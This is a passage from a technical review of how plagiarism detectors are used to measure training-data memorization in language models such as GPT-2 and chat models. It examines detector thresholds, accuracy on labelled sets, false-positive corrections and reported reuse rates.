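The ferry match fails the length test too. The two matched sentences total 121 characters in the continuation and 112 in the source. The opening sentences did not form a seed because their cosine was only 0.22. If they had, the passages would have been 180 and 153 characters long, and the program would have reported them.

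The last step handles summaries. A summary may draw its sentences from widely separated parts of a long source, so detecting it requires allowing a large gap between matches. In ordinary reuse, a gap that large would join separate matches and include the unrelated text between them. Because the type of reuse isn't known in advance, the program runs grouping and filtering twice, with maxgap at 4 and at 24, and compares the total length of the passages found in each text. If the passages in the suspicious document are much shorter than those in the source, it reports the result for 24. Otherwise it reports the result for 4.

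### Very short texts

The weighting formula fails when each text is a single sentence. Zeng and colleagues give "My name is Jack" and "Jack is my name" as an example of paraphrase. If those are the two texts, |D| is 2 and every word occurs in both sentences, so every weight is log(2/2) = 0. The cosine is then zero divided by zero, and no seed forms.

Under this formula, two one-sentence texts can never match, even if they are identical and 300 characters long. Any word they share occurs in both sentences, so its weight is zero, and only unshared words have a positive weight. The numerator of the cosine similarity is therefore zero. The Dice coefficient is also zero, because it ignores words of zero weight. BM25 avoids this problem by adding 1 inside the logarithm, which keeps every weight above zero.

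The effect weakens gradually as the texts get longer. Take two sentences of equal length, in which no word is repeated and every shared word occurs only in those two sentences. With N sentences in the two texts together, shared words have a weight of log(N/2) and unshared words have the larger weight log N. If p is the proportion of shared words, the cosine is

p × log²(N/2) / (p × log²(N/2) + (1 − p) × log²(N))

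Setting this equal to 0.33 gives the proportion needed for a seed:

| Sentences in the two texts together | Words the pair must share |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | no proportion is enough |
| 3 | 78% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 6 | 57% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 45% |
| 100 | 41% |

The detector can thus match a rewording in a long document but miss the same rewording in a short one. This matters little for Lee and colleagues, who compare whole documents, but it could matter a great deal for Zeng and colleagues, whose suffixes are sometimes very short. Their translation inputs are often single sentences, so the suffix is only part of a sentence. If the model also generates one sentence, the seeding step cannot find a match. The zero they report for translation may therefore be partly due to the detector.

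The published algorithm does not correct for this. A later version of the program added a separate method for finding exact copies, which may catch identical sentences, but detecting a reworded sentence would still depend on the sentence vectors. Anyone applying the program to short texts should first run it on a few known one-sentence pairs to see how much it misses.

### Which version the studies ran

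The program has two versions. The download page for the first, *Text Alignment System for Plagiarism Detection, version 1.0* (2014), describes it as the contest entry and marks it as superseded. The second, *Text Alignment System for Plagiarism Detection, version 2.0* (2015), took part in the 2015 contest, which announced no winner. *Dynamically adjustable approach through obfuscation type recognition* (Sanchez-Perez, Gelbukh and Sidorov, 2015) describes the second version's new method for detecting verbatim copies and its more elaborate way of choosing between possible outputs.

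Lee and colleagues cite the paper on version 1.0, but their description seems to match version 2.0. They write that they used an "improved version of the winning method" and list identifying the type of rewording as a step before seeding. Version 1.0 has no such step and separates summaries from everything else only at the end, by comparing lengths. Lee and colleagues also set a minimum length for exact common substrings, which is not among the published settings of version 1.0. Version 2.0 returns a type of reuse and a summary flag for each pair of texts.

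Zeng and colleagues list the same steps in the same order and say they follow the earlier pipeline, so they probably ran version 2.0 as well. Both studies link to the contest page, PAN's *Text Alignment 2014* (2014), which offers a simple baseline program. Anyone who ran that baseline would be using a different and much weaker detector.

The worked example uses the thresholds from version 1.0, 0.33 and 0.4, and may not fully apply to other versions. Sanchez-Perez and colleagues report later getting better results with different values for cosine and Dice, so version 2.0 may accept some sentence pairs that version 1.0 rejects. Neither memorization study lists its similarity thresholds, so reproducing the rates exactly would require the original code and settings.

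### The checks added for paraphrases

Lee and colleagues checked the program's results by hand and found two recurring errors among the paraphrase matches. Some matches were near-copies that differed by a single character and belonged in the verbatim group. Others were sentences that looked alike but contained different numbers or dates. For example, "The tug arrived on May 3 with 12 crew" has nearly the same word vector as "The tug arrived on May 9 with 15 crew", although the two report different events.

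The pipeline adds two checks to the detector. The first uses a version of the language model RoBERTa trained to estimate the probability that two sentences are paraphrases. The second uses named-entity recognition, software that marks dates, quantities, names of people and places, and similar items. After the detector reports a paraphrase, the pipeline splits both passages into sentences. It accepts the match only if at least one pair of sentences, one from each passage, has a RoBERTa score between 0.5 and 0.998 and both sentences contain exactly the same set of entities.

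| Condition | Error it removes | True paraphrases it discards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score of at least 0.5 | Sentences that share words but differ in meaning | Heavy rewordings that the classifier fails to recognize |
| Score of at most 0.998 | Near-copies labelled as paraphrases | Light rewordings that the classifier is almost certain about |
| Same entities | Sentences that differ in a name, date or number | Rewordings that drop, shorten or respell an entity, such as "Captain Adeyemi" for "Ruth Adeyemi" |

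The upper limit is a crude way to separate copying from paraphrase. The classifier's score estimates how likely two sentences are to mean the same thing, so a pair with quite different wording can still score very high. The exact limit is also uncertain, since Lee and colleagues give 0.998 in their main text and 0.99 in a footnote. The difference matters because classifiers of this kind often give scores very close to 0 or 1, and a score of 0.995 would be below the first limit but above the second.

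The entity check is strict for sentences with many entities and has no effect on sentences with none. If the software marks "noon" and "midday" as times, the tug sentences fail because the two words differ. "Nobody was hurt" and "There were no injuries" contain no names or dates, so their entity sets are both empty and presumably count as equal. This is a drawback for measuring memorization, because a sentence full of names is strong evidence that a model trained on a particular source, and a stock phrase is only weak evidence.

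One pair of sentences that passes the checks is enough to validate a whole passage. If each passage has five sentences and the pipeline tries every combination, there are 25 chances to pass, so the checks are more lenient for long passages than for short ones. They also apply only to paraphrase matches, so a condensed passage with the wrong date can still count as an idea match.

Zeng and colleagues use the same classifier but keep the matches it rejects. They call a paraphrase match "high-confidence" if any pair of sentences scores between 0.5 and 0.99 and "low-confidence" otherwise, and count both in the total. For one summarization model, the low-confidence matches, which Lee and colleagues would have discarded, made up nearly half of all flagged continuations.

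The low-confidence group is hard to interpret. Zeng and colleagues define it in one place as scores below 0.5, but the rule in their appendix also includes passages whose pairs all score above 0.99. The group may therefore mix doubtful resemblances with near-copies, which are among the clearest signs of memorization.

### How a match gets its label

The detector labels each match using simple properties of the two texts. A match is verbatim if the texts share a sufficiently long run of identical characters. Of the remaining matches, those that look like summaries are labeled idea matches, and the rest are labeled paraphrases. PAN used slightly different categories. Its test documents contained unaltered copies, passages with random changes, passages translated into another language and back, and summaries. The paraphrase label appears to cover both the random changes and the translations.

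Version 1.0 identifies a summary by a large difference in length between the matched passages. It does not check whether the shorter passage preserves the main point of the longer one, so three sentences that repeat minor details from a 20-sentence article could qualify. A good summary in new wording would form no seeds, and the program would miss it. The program also looks only for a suspicious passage much shorter than its source, so it would treat an expansion as ordinary reuse instead of an idea match. Version 2.0 may handle expansions because it chooses between outputs differently.

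Zeng and colleagues give each case only one label, even if a continuation copies one paragraph of a source exactly and rewords the next. The share of verbatim matches therefore does not measure how much of the reproduced text is verbatim, and a model with a low paraphrase rate may still paraphrase often.

### Minimum lengths

The two studies also set very different minimum lengths. Lee and colleagues require any match to span at least 150 characters (about 30 words) in each text, and a verbatim match to include a common substring of at least 256 characters (about 50 words). Zeng and colleagues set a single minimum of 50 characters (about 10 words). These word counts assume about five characters per word, including spaces.

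Lee and colleagues chose strict limits to get a lower bound on the amount of reuse. They also left out sentences in proper quotation marks because quoting is not plagiarism, although a model may well have memorized a quotation. With a minimum of ten words, the detector finds many more short reproductions, such as a sentence from a patient's message, but also many more stock phrases.

Applying both sets of rules to the same cases shows how far apart the verdicts can be. The table assumes that the detector finds each passage and that no other sentences in it change the result:

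| Overlap between continuation and source | Rules of Lee and colleagues | Rules of Zeng and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact copy of 300 characters | verbatim | verbatim |
| Exact copy of 200 characters | probably no match | verbatim |
| Exact copy of the 57-character apology for the delay | no match | verbatim |
| Rewording of 200 characters, same entities, score of 0.8 | paraphrase | high-confidence paraphrase |
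| Rewording of 200 characters, same entities, score of 0.3 | no match | low-confidence paraphrase |
| The two matched ferry sentences | no match | paraphrase |

In the second row, the 200-character copy is too short for the verbatim rule. It is long enough to count as a paraphrase, but identical sentences should score above 0.998, so the upper limit excludes it. Lee and colleagues describe no step that moves such a case back into the verbatim group, so their method may count a 200-character rewording as reuse but miss an exact copy of the same passage.

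The two sets of rates can't be converted to one scale, because the effect of raising the minimum length from 50 to 150 characters depends on how long a model's reproductions are. The rate hardly changes if the model mostly reproduces whole paragraphs, but it may fall almost to zero if most reproductions are single sentences. A fair comparison would require running both models' output through the same detector, treating low-confidence matches the same way, and reporting the rate at several minimum lengths.

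## How often the detector is right on labelled examples

To estimate real reuse from a flagged rate, researchers need the detector's recall r and false-positive rate φ. They estimate both by running the detector on pairs of texts whose relationship they already know, usually because a program produced one text from the other. The results depend a good deal on how the program produced it.

### Contest scores

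The original version of the detector won PAN's 2014 contest with an overall score of 0.878. PAN lists the runner-up at 0.869 and its own simple baseline at 0.422. The score, called plagdet, combines precision, recall and a penalty for breaking up matches:

plagdet = F₁ / log₂(1 + granularity)

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision and recall here depend on which characters a program marks as reused, so finding half of a copied passage earns partial credit. Granularity is the average number of separate reports for each passage the program finds. F₁ is divided by log₂(1 + granularity), so a granularity of 1 carries no penalty, and a program that reports every passage in three pieces has its F₁ halved.

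A program with a granularity of 1 could score 0.878 with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.857, or with a precision of 0.973 and a recall of 0.80, so the score does not mean that the program is right 88% of the time. The score also averages over kinds of reuse that differ greatly in difficulty, so it gives no separate figure for paraphrases or summaries.

### Two labelled sets and a hand check

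Lee and colleagues measured accuracy for each type of reuse with their full pipeline, which adds two checks on paraphrases to the contest program. Their first test set, from PAN's 2013 contest, has 1,001 pairs of documents with no reuse, 1,001 with unaltered copies, 2,002 with reworded passages and 1,186 with summaries. Programs reworded the passages by replacing random words with synonyms from a database, or by translating sentences into another language and back. Summarization programs produced the summaries.

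Lee and colleagues built the second set from the public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, with 1,000 pairs of each type. The copies are 500-character extracts. For the paraphrases, they took five sentences from each source and used a model to translate them into German and back into English. For the summaries, they used one model to pick out the main sentences and another to rewrite them, which left little shared wording.

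They also checked 200 of the contest program's results on their own data by hand, 50 each for verbatim, paraphrase, idea and no reuse. Only 51% of the paraphrase matches were correct, so they added the two checks. The last row of the table gives the precision with those checks.

| Test | Verbatim | Paraphrase | Idea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 contest set, precision | 0.995 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
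| 2013 contest set, recall | 0.986 | 0.723 | 0.412 |
| Set from GPT-2's corpus, precision | 0.96 | 0.846 | 0.99 |
| Set from GPT-2's corpus, recall | 0.87 | 0.785 | 0.30 |
| Hand check after the additions, precision | 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.62 |

The pipeline finds nearly all unaltered copies in the contest set, about three quarters of the paraphrases in each set, and well under half of the summaries. Because back-translation tends to keep sentence order and many content words, recall for these paraphrases is probably higher than it would be for freer rewordings.

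Precision measures something different in each test. Every pair in the set from GPT-2's corpus contains reuse, so when the pipeline reports reuse, its only possible error is the wrong label, such as "paraphrase" for a copy. We therefore can't use this set to measure how often the pipeline flags unrelated text, and its precision of 0.846 for paraphrases doesn't help estimate φ.

Mislabelled pairs still count towards recall for reuse of any kind, because the flagged rate includes a copy even if the pipeline calls it a paraphrase. If each pair received one label, the published figures imply about 36 wrong "verbatim" labels, 143 wrong "paraphrase" labels and 3 wrong "idea" labels. Adding these 182 to the 1,955 correctly labelled pairs gives 2,137 flagged pairs out of 3,000, a recall of 71%. That average holds only for an equal mix of copies, paraphrases and summaries. Recall would be much lower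 for a model that mostly summarizes its sources.

The hand check is more relevant to memorization because it used model-generated text, but it covered only about 50 cases per type. The 95% intervals are therefore wide, at roughly 0.76 to 0.94 for the paraphrase precision of 0.88 and 0.48 to 0.74 for the idea precision of 0.62. Lee and colleagues also seem to have measured the improvement on the same cases they used to decide which errors to fix, which tends to overstate the improvement.

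The check also covered pairs in which the pipeline had found no reuse, and about 8% of them contained some. If these pairs were typical of GPT-2's output, the pipeline would miss far more cases than it detects. But Lee and colleagues do not say how they chose the pairs, and a selection of similar-looking pairs would contain more reuse than a random one.

### Are the flagged rates a lower bound?

Lee and colleagues argue that their pipeline has high precision and low recall, so the reuse they report is only a lower bound on what exists. A short calculation shows when this follows. Let P be the precision on the texts under study. The number of correct reports equals P times the number of flagged documents, and it also equals r times the number of documents with true reuse. Hence

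true rate = flagged rate × P / r

The flagged rate is a lower bound on the true rate of reuse only if the precision P is at least as large as the recall r. Precision depends on how common reuse is, so this condition must hold for the texts the claim covers. Suppose r is 0.785 and the false positive rate φ is 0.3%. In a test with 2,000 paraphrases and 1,000 clean pairs, the pipeline would make 1,570 correct reports and three false ones, a precision of 99.8%. Among 10,000 generated documents of which only three contain a paraphrase, it would make about two correct reports and 30 false ones, a precision of 7%.

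A correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests avoids P altogether. It rearranges the equation for the flagged rate:

true rate = (flagged rate − φ) / (r − φ)

In one of the GPT-2 settings that Lee and colleagues tested, the pipeline reported paraphrases in 32 of 10,000 documents, or 0.32%. With r = 0.785, the corrected rate depends almost entirely on φ:

| False-positive rate φ | False alarms expected in 10,000 documents | Corrected rate |
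| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.41% |
| 0.07% | 7 | 0.32% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.28% |
| 0.3% | 30 | 0.03% |

The lower-bound claim therefore fails for this setting if φ exceeds about 0.07%, or seven false alarms in 10,000 documents. The claim can hold at a higher φ when the detector flags a larger share of documents. For one of the fine-tuned models, which had a paraphrase rate of 5.48%, it would hold for a φ of up to 1.2%.

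The contest set is too small to show whether φ is below 0.07%. The paraphrase precision of 1.00 is consistent with no false alarms in the 1,001 clean pairs, but a detector with a true φ of 0.3% would still have a 5% chance of raising none. The verbatim precision of 0.995 implies about five false alarms, or 0.5% of the clean pairs, though some of those may be passages that two documents actually share. If φ is near 0.1%, measuring it with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points would take about 100,000 clean documents.

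The hand check offers some support. With a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.785, the true paraphrase rate would be 0.32% × 0.88 / 0.785 = 0.36%, slightly above the flagged rate. At the lower end of the interval for precision, it would be 0.31%, slightly below. Precision exceeds recall by a wider margin for idea matches, where even the low end of the precision interval, 0.48, is above the recall of 0.41 or 0.30.

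Missed sources also strengthen the claim. The r in the correction covers the search as well, which the labelled tests skip. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much a search might miss. For this contest, language models wrote 200 artificial papers, each by merging two to four real ones, and contestants had to find the sources among 100,000 papers. A plain BM25 search put 58% of the sources in its top ten. The winning team searched with one sentence at a time, combined BM25 with embeddings, and reached 85%.

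If the search in the GPT-2 study also found 58% of the sources, recall r would fall to 0.58 × 0.785 = 0.45. The corrected rate would then be 0.71% if there were no false alarms, and the measured rate would be a lower bound as long as the false-alarm rate φ was at most 0.18%. The 58% figure is only a rough guide, because it comes from merged scientific papers, which are quite unlike GPT-2's output.

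The claim that the flagged rate is a lower bound is well supported for summaries, plausible for paraphrases, and unproven where the flagged rate is a fraction of a percent. Even where the claim holds, the rate is a lower bound on resemblance, not on memorization.

### Ten similar candidates

The contest set measures false alarms per pair of documents, but the correction uses φ, the rate per generated document. Comparing a document with ten candidates carries up to ten times the risk of a false alarm as comparing it with one. A rate of 0.03% per pair could therefore become 0.3% per document, which would account for nearly all of the 0.32%. Keeping φ below 0.07% would require a rate of at most 0.007% per pair. Even if a test produced no false alarms, it would need about 43,000 clean pairs to show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low.

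The clean pairs in older test sets are also too easy. *PlagBench* notes that they consist of random or dissimilar documents. The search, however, retrieves the texts most similar to the continuation.

*PlagBench*, which first appeared in 2024, tests Lee and colleagues' detector on harder clean pairs. A language model wrote its own continuation of a source text from the text's first two sentences, two keywords and the genre. Human annotators then confirmed that the continuation neither paraphrased nor summarized the source. The detector still flagged about 79 of 405 such continuations, or 20%. The rate ranged from 16% for GPT-4 Turbo's continuations to 22% for GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

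This setup resembles memorization experiments that prompt a model with the opening of a training text. The ferry story shows how such false alarms can arise. Because they share the opening sentence used as the prompt, the real report and any other continuation are both likely to mention the ferry, the passengers, the harbor and the crew.

The 20% figure doesn't apply directly to those experiments, however. The source texts in *PlagBench* seem to have included the two opening sentences, so a continuation that repeated its prompt would match them, whereas Zeng and colleagues compare continuations only with suffixes. The keywords also steered the continuations toward their sources. The detector may have run with looser settings than in the GPT-2 study, since it flagged 86% of the summaries in *PlagBench*, more than twice its recall on the contest set.

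A false-positive rate near 20% would greatly affect estimates of the true rate. If a study reported a flagged rate of 30% and the detector had a recall of 84% (its figure for paraphrases in *PlagBench*), the true rate would be about 21% with a false-positive rate of 16%, 16% with a false-positive rate of 20%, and 13% with a false-positive rate of 22%.

In the GPT-2 study, φ for paraphrases can hardly be above 0.32%, because false alarms alone would produce a flagged rate of about φ and the flagged rate for paraphrases was only 0.32%. GPT-2 wrote those documents without an opening from the training data, so they were less likely to resemble any particular source. A high flagged rate doesn't set such a low limit on φ, so a study that reports one needs its own measurement of φ on text the model has never seen.

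### Rewordings by language models

The labelled sets date from before language models could reword text well. Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues describe a newer set in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (2025). They matched each of 100,000 scientific papers with the most similar other paper. In most pairs, they had one of three language models reword paragraphs from one paper, then replaced 20% to 100% of the other paper's paragraphs with the rewordings. In some cases they instructed the model to keep as little of the original wording as possible.

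A word-matching program from the 2012 contest found only 8% of the reused text in this set, compared with 35% in older test data. An embedding model that matched paragraphs by meaning did best, with a recall of 0.82 and a precision of 0.58. The newer methods also did poorly on the older data, where one team's recall fell from 0.57 to 0.03.

Greiner-Petter and colleagues did not test the 2014 winner. It tolerates changed words better than the 2012 program, so it would presumably find more than 8%. But the recall of 0.72 to 0.79 on back-translated text probably overstates how well it would detect thorough rewordings by a language model. It is less clear how far this applies to memorization, because a model that drifts into paraphrasing its training text has not been instructed to hide the source and may keep more of the original words.

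The 2025 set also includes pairs in which a language model reworded a paper's own paragraphs without using the other paper. Two of the embedding models flagged these paragraphs more often than the plagiarized ones, one of them twice as often. Greiner-Petter and colleagues attribute these false alarms to how they chose the pairs, because two papers on nearly the same subject have similar paragraphs throughout, whether or not one copies the other.

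The task organizers have since moved away from tests of this kind. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) argues that marking the exact boundaries of a reused passage means less when the passage has been heavily reworded. The 2026 contest scored only the search for sources, so it produced no new accuracy figures for detectors.

### Language models as judges

A language model can also compare the two texts directly. In *PlagBench*, GPT-4 Turbo recognized 94% of the paraphrases and flagged 10% of the clean continuations, half as many as Lee and colleagues' detector did. It labelled only 16% of the summaries correctly, mostly because it called them paraphrases, an error that would not change a flagged rate. The commercial checker GPTZero flagged none of the clean continuations, but it found only 3% of the paraphrases and 37% of the exact copies.

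Results vary widely with the model and the texts. In *Beyond Representational Similarity*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) used similar prompts to have Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, judge pairs from the 2025 contest data. It flagged practically every pair, including at least 99.7% of those without reuse. The papers were often too long for the prompt, so the middle of each long document was missing. This result is therefore weak evidence about larger or more recent models.

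Training on different kinds of rewording can also help. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, reports that models trained this way identified plagiarism in Wikipedia text with 89.6% accuracy, compared with 78.4% for people. On scientific papers, the models reached 66.5% and people 55.7%. Accuracy depends on the mix of cases, so r and φ cannot be calculated from these figures alone. The results suggest that human judgments, the standard in checks like Lee and colleagues', contain errors too.

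### Testing whether the source helps to predict the text

Guo and colleagues propose source-conditioned description-length gain (SCDG), a measure based on compressing text with a language model rather than comparing wording or embeddings. The higher the probability a language model gives to a text, the fewer bits it takes to store the text with that model's help. If one text reuses another, giving the model the source should make the reused parts easier to predict, so the text should take fewer bits to store.

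The method runs a language model over the suspicious text twice, once alone and once with the candidate source in front of it. For each token xₜ, the gain is

gₜ = ln Pr(xₜ | source, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − ln Pr(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The score is the average gain over all tokens or over only the largest gains. Averaging only the largest gains makes a short reused passage easier to detect in a long text. A pair counts as reuse if its score is above a threshold.

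In the ferry example, a model might give "Adeyemi" a probability of 0.01% after "Ruth", but 90% when it is also given the original report, a gain of ln(9,000) = 9.1. The probability of "help" after "radioed for" might rise from 80% to 85%, a gain of only 0.06. The measure thus gives little weight to stock phrases, which a model can predict without the source. This is an advantage over the contest program, which can weight "and" as heavily as "Adeyemi" in a short text.

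To check that the gain comes from the source, Guo and colleagues took 300 pairs and replaced some or all of the source passage with unrelated news text of the same length. The average gain on reused text was about 0.16 to 0.17 higher with the full source passage than with none of it, or roughly an 18% increase in a token's typical probability. On newly written text, the gain was only 0.01 to 0.02 higher.

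On the 2025 contest data, the method detected reuse with a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.97, but it also flagged 20% of the pairs without reuse. The precision is high because 70% of the test pairs contained reuse. If only 1% did, the same error rates would give a precision below 5%. A simple measure of shared word sequences had nearly the same recall, 0.96, but flagged 39% of the pairs without reuse.

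Guo and colleagues then tested pairs of news articles about the same event. The average gain flagged 63% of them, only slightly better than a BM25 score, which flagged 71%. A variant that combines the mean gain, the median gain and the share of tokens with a positive gain flagged only two of 1,600 pairs (0.125%). Nobody had checked the pairs for reuse, so some may contain copied text, and the correct share to flag is unknown.

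The 0.125% is weaker evidence than it looks. Guo and colleagues fitted this variant on 6,400 other news pairs, all labelled as clean, while every example of reuse came from scientific papers. It could therefore do well on the news test partly by learning to tell news from science. Its results on the scientific pairs fit this explanation, since a precision of 0.826 and a recall of 0.828 imply that it flagged about 41% of the clean ones, twice the rate of the main method.

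SCDG would have another problem as a measure of memorization. The gain is small whenever the scoring model can already predict the text without help, as it can if it has memorized the source. Many models share large parts of their training data, so the method might miss the most widely memorized passages unless the scoring model had never trained on them.

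## Observational studies of freely generated text

Lee and colleagues built their pipeline to find out how often GPT-2 reuses its training text when it isn't prompted with any. OpenAI had published a large collection of GPT-2's output, generated by giving the model only the marker that separates documents. The collection covers three decoding methods for each of GPT-2's four sizes, which range from 124 million to 1.5 billion weights. Lee and colleagues took 10,000 documents from each of the twelve combinations and searched for their sources in OpenWebText, the public reconstruction of GPT-2's unreleased training data.

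### Flagged rates for GPT-2

| Decoding method | Verbatim | Paraphrase | Idea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature | 0.47% | 0.16% | 0.05% |
| Top-k | 0.65% | 0.32% | 0.38% |
| Top-p | 0.70% | 0.32% | 0.15% |

These rates are for a single model size, which the paper does not name. It is probably the smallest, because the fine-tuned models in the same comparison are all that size. It is not the largest, whose total rate was about 1.5% with temperature sampling, compared with 0.68% here.

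Larger models produced more matches when OpenAI sampled with temperature. With top-k and top-p, the match rate rose with model size, peaked at the second-largest model, and fell for the largest. Lee and colleagues suggest that errors in detecting paraphrase and idea matches may explain the drop. That is plausible, but if detector errors can reverse the order of two models, they could also produce some of the smaller differences between the others.

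At every model size, top-k and top-p sampling led to more matches than plain sampling. The documents labeled "temperature" come from plain sampling, because OpenAI set the temperature to 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Top-k and top-p both remove improbable tokens, and Lee and colleagues conjecture that this pushes the model toward memorized ones. Suppose each correct token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 95%, and the tokens outside the top 40 have a combined probability of 2% at each step. Plain sampling reproduces the whole passage 7.7% of the time. With k = 40, the probability of each correct token rises to 0.95 / 0.98 = 96.9%, and the whole passage appears 21% of the time.

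Another possible explanation is that text without improbable words is more conventional, and conventional text resembles more documents by chance. The table fits this explanation at least in part, because verbatim matches are the hardest to produce by chance and increased the least. Compared with plain sampling, top-k and top-p raised verbatim matches by 38% and 49%, doubled paraphrase matches, and multiplied idea matches by three to eight.

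The verbatim matches are good evidence of memorization. Their median length was 483 characters, and the longest was 5,920. One was a personal recollection of people gathering at a blockade to protect trees, which no model would compose word for word by accident. Many others were boilerplate, such as a newsletter sign-up notice that occurred up to 9,978 times in OpenWebText. But the median copied passage occurred six times, and some occurred no more than twice.

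### Fine-tuned models

Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned three copies of the smallest GPT-2, one on about 278,000 patent claims, one on the opening paragraphs of 200,000 papers related to COVID-19, and one on 250,000 abstracts of scientific papers. They again generated 10,000 documents for each decoding method without a training prefix. This time they searched both OpenWebText and the fine-tuning data. The table gives the rates for top-k sampling:

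| Model | Searched in | Verbatim | Paraphrase | Idea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COVID-19 | Fine-tuning data | 0.46% | 5.48% | 4.85% |
| COVID-19 | OpenWebText | 0% | 0.79% | 1.22% |
| Patents | Fine-tuning data | 0% | 0.02% | 0% |
| Patents | OpenWebText | 0% | 1.71% | 1.61% |
| Abstracts | Fine-tuning data | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Abstracts | OpenWebText | 0% | 0% | 0.01% |

Fine-tuning almost eliminated exact copies of web text. The pipeline matched more than a tenth of the COVID-19 model's documents to the fine-tuning data, mostly as paraphrases and reused ideas. With plain sampling, it matched only 1.75%.

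Oddly, the pipeline matched the patent model's output to general web pages far more often than to patents, even though the model had just finished training on patents. One flagged paraphrase paired a generated claim about an electrical circuit with a web page that quoted an Apple patent. An idea match paired a method for testing electrical connections with a sentence about current passing through the earth. These matches look like chance resemblances between technical texts.

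The near-zero rate against the patents themselves may be an artifact of the detector. A patent claim is conventionally a single sentence, and the sentence weighting in the published detector cannot match two one-sentence texts. If so, the low rate is a poor measure of how much patent text the model memorized.

### Removing similar documents before training

Lee and colleagues suspected that the models reproduced text that appeared in several similar versions in their training data, so they trained pairs of models with and without such text. They first measured the original GPT-2's perplexity on each fine-tuning document, which is lower when the model predicts the text more easily. They took low perplexity as a sign that a document resembles GPT-2's original training data. They trained one model after removing the 30% of documents with the lowest perplexity, and another without this filter.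 In a separate test, they removed 11,120 COVID-19 papers that were very similar to others in the set, and compared the resulting model with one trained on an equally large random selection.

| Removed before training | Model | Searched in | Flagged rate, unfiltered | Flagged rate, filtered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easily predicted documents | Patents | OpenWebText | 4.4% | 2.7% |
| Easily predicted documents | COVID-19 | OpenWebText | 3.5% | 1.8% |
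| Similar documents | COVID-19 | Fine-tuning data | 11.0% | 8.0% |

These are again totals for top-k, from 5,000 documents per model. All three reductions are statistically significant, but the test accounts only for chance variation in the generated documents. Retraining a model on a slightly different selection of documents can also change its flagged rate. The COVID-19 model in the previous table also had no filter, and its total rate against OpenWebText was 2.0%. It therefore differs from this table's unfiltered model almost as much as the filtered model does. The two unfiltered models trained on different numbers of papers, so they are not exact repeats, but the comparison makes the effect of the perplexity filter uncertain.

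The result for similar papers is more reliable, because the two unfiltered COVID-19 models had nearly the same rate against the fine-tuning data, 10.8% and 11.0%. Removing under 6% of the papers cut the flagged rate by more than a quarter. Repetition is known to increase memorization, which could explain the drop. But a model trained on less repetitive papers may also write less repetitive text, which would match fewer papers by chance. The number of verbatim matches stayed at 11 with top-k and fell from 21 to 11 with top-p, but these counts are too small to show which explanation is right.

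### Two flagged paraphrases

Individual matches show how hard it is to infer a source from resemblance. For example, the COVID-19 model wrote that natural killer cell development matters to the immune system because it provides the "first line of defense against diverse pathogens." The pipeline matched this to a paper that describes these cells as important in the "first line of immune defense against any viral infection."

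The two sentences mean nearly the same thing, but they state a textbook fact about natural killer cells, and "first line of defense" is the usual way to put it. Many of the 200,000 papers probably contain a similar sentence. A model that had learned the fact from other papers could have written the same thing, and so could an immunology student who had read none of them. The match shows that the model learned something about immunology, but not that it memorized this paper.

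The other example is a photo caption that GPT-2 generated. It credits a Reuters photographer and describes Donald and Melania Trump arriving with their son at a New Year's Eve party at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida. The supposed source credits the same photographer and mentions the same family and club, but it describes the family on the presidential plane on the way there. The captions describe different moments, so neither paraphrases the other. The generated caption also includes a full date, which the supposed source lacks. The pipeline should reject sentences with different dates, so another pair of sentences in the same passages presumably passed its checks.

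Much of the resemblance comes from genre. News captions follow a fixed pattern of credit, names, event, place and date, and GPT-2's training data would have contained the same names in that pattern many times. The generated caption could also be a copy of a real caption from that party. In that case GPT-2 memorized a text, but the pipeline found the wrong source and mislabeled the match.

One way to separate such cases is to count how many training documents contain the passage. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) does this for exact matches, using stretches of output to which the model assigned high probability. It classifies a stretch as memorization if fewer than five documents contain it and as frequently encountered text if more than 50 do. About 20% of the stretches occurred in at least one document but fewer than 50, few enough for a person to review.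 A similar count for paraphrases would probably have put the sentence about natural killer cells in the frequently encountered category. The count is only a guide, because a model can also memorize a text that appears thousands of times in its training data.

### Chat models with secret training data

Outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial models, so *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) used a stand-in corpus of 10 terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022. The researchers tested eleven chat models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1, on 3,696 ordinary writing tasks, such as a travel post about Rwanda or a tutorial on setting up a web server. They then measured the overlap rate, the share of characters in each answer that belong to an exact match of at least 50 characters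 with the corpus. They subtracted any overlap with the prompt to avoid counting text copied from it.

The average overlap rate ranged from about 7% for Google's Gemini models to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Results were similar in nearly 73,000 real conversations with older models. Explanatory writing had at least three times the overlap of creative writing, and encyclopedia articles averaged over 27%.

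These figures can't be compared with those for GPT-2, because they are percentages of characters, not documents. For example, a 1,000-character answer with two separate 60-character stock phrases has an overlap rate of 12%, but it would have no match under Lee and colleagues' rules because both phrases are shorter than the minimum length.

Long copies were rare. About 2.5% of answers contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. The longest matches included 1,170 characters from a Wikipedia article on black holes and 1,024 characters of server configuration. Some 50-character matches were distinctive, such as a fragment about the frequency of microwaves that appears on only a few web pages, while others were clichés, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse."

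A stand-in corpus can miss true sources because it lacks private data and anything published after March 2022, so Aerni and colleagues call their rates a lower bound on reproduction from the training data. But the stand-in may also contain pages that a developer never used, and matches with those pages are not reproduction of training data. The rates are a lower bound only if the missed sources outweigh these false matches. OpenWebText has the same two problems on a smaller scale, since it was built to imitate a known corpus.

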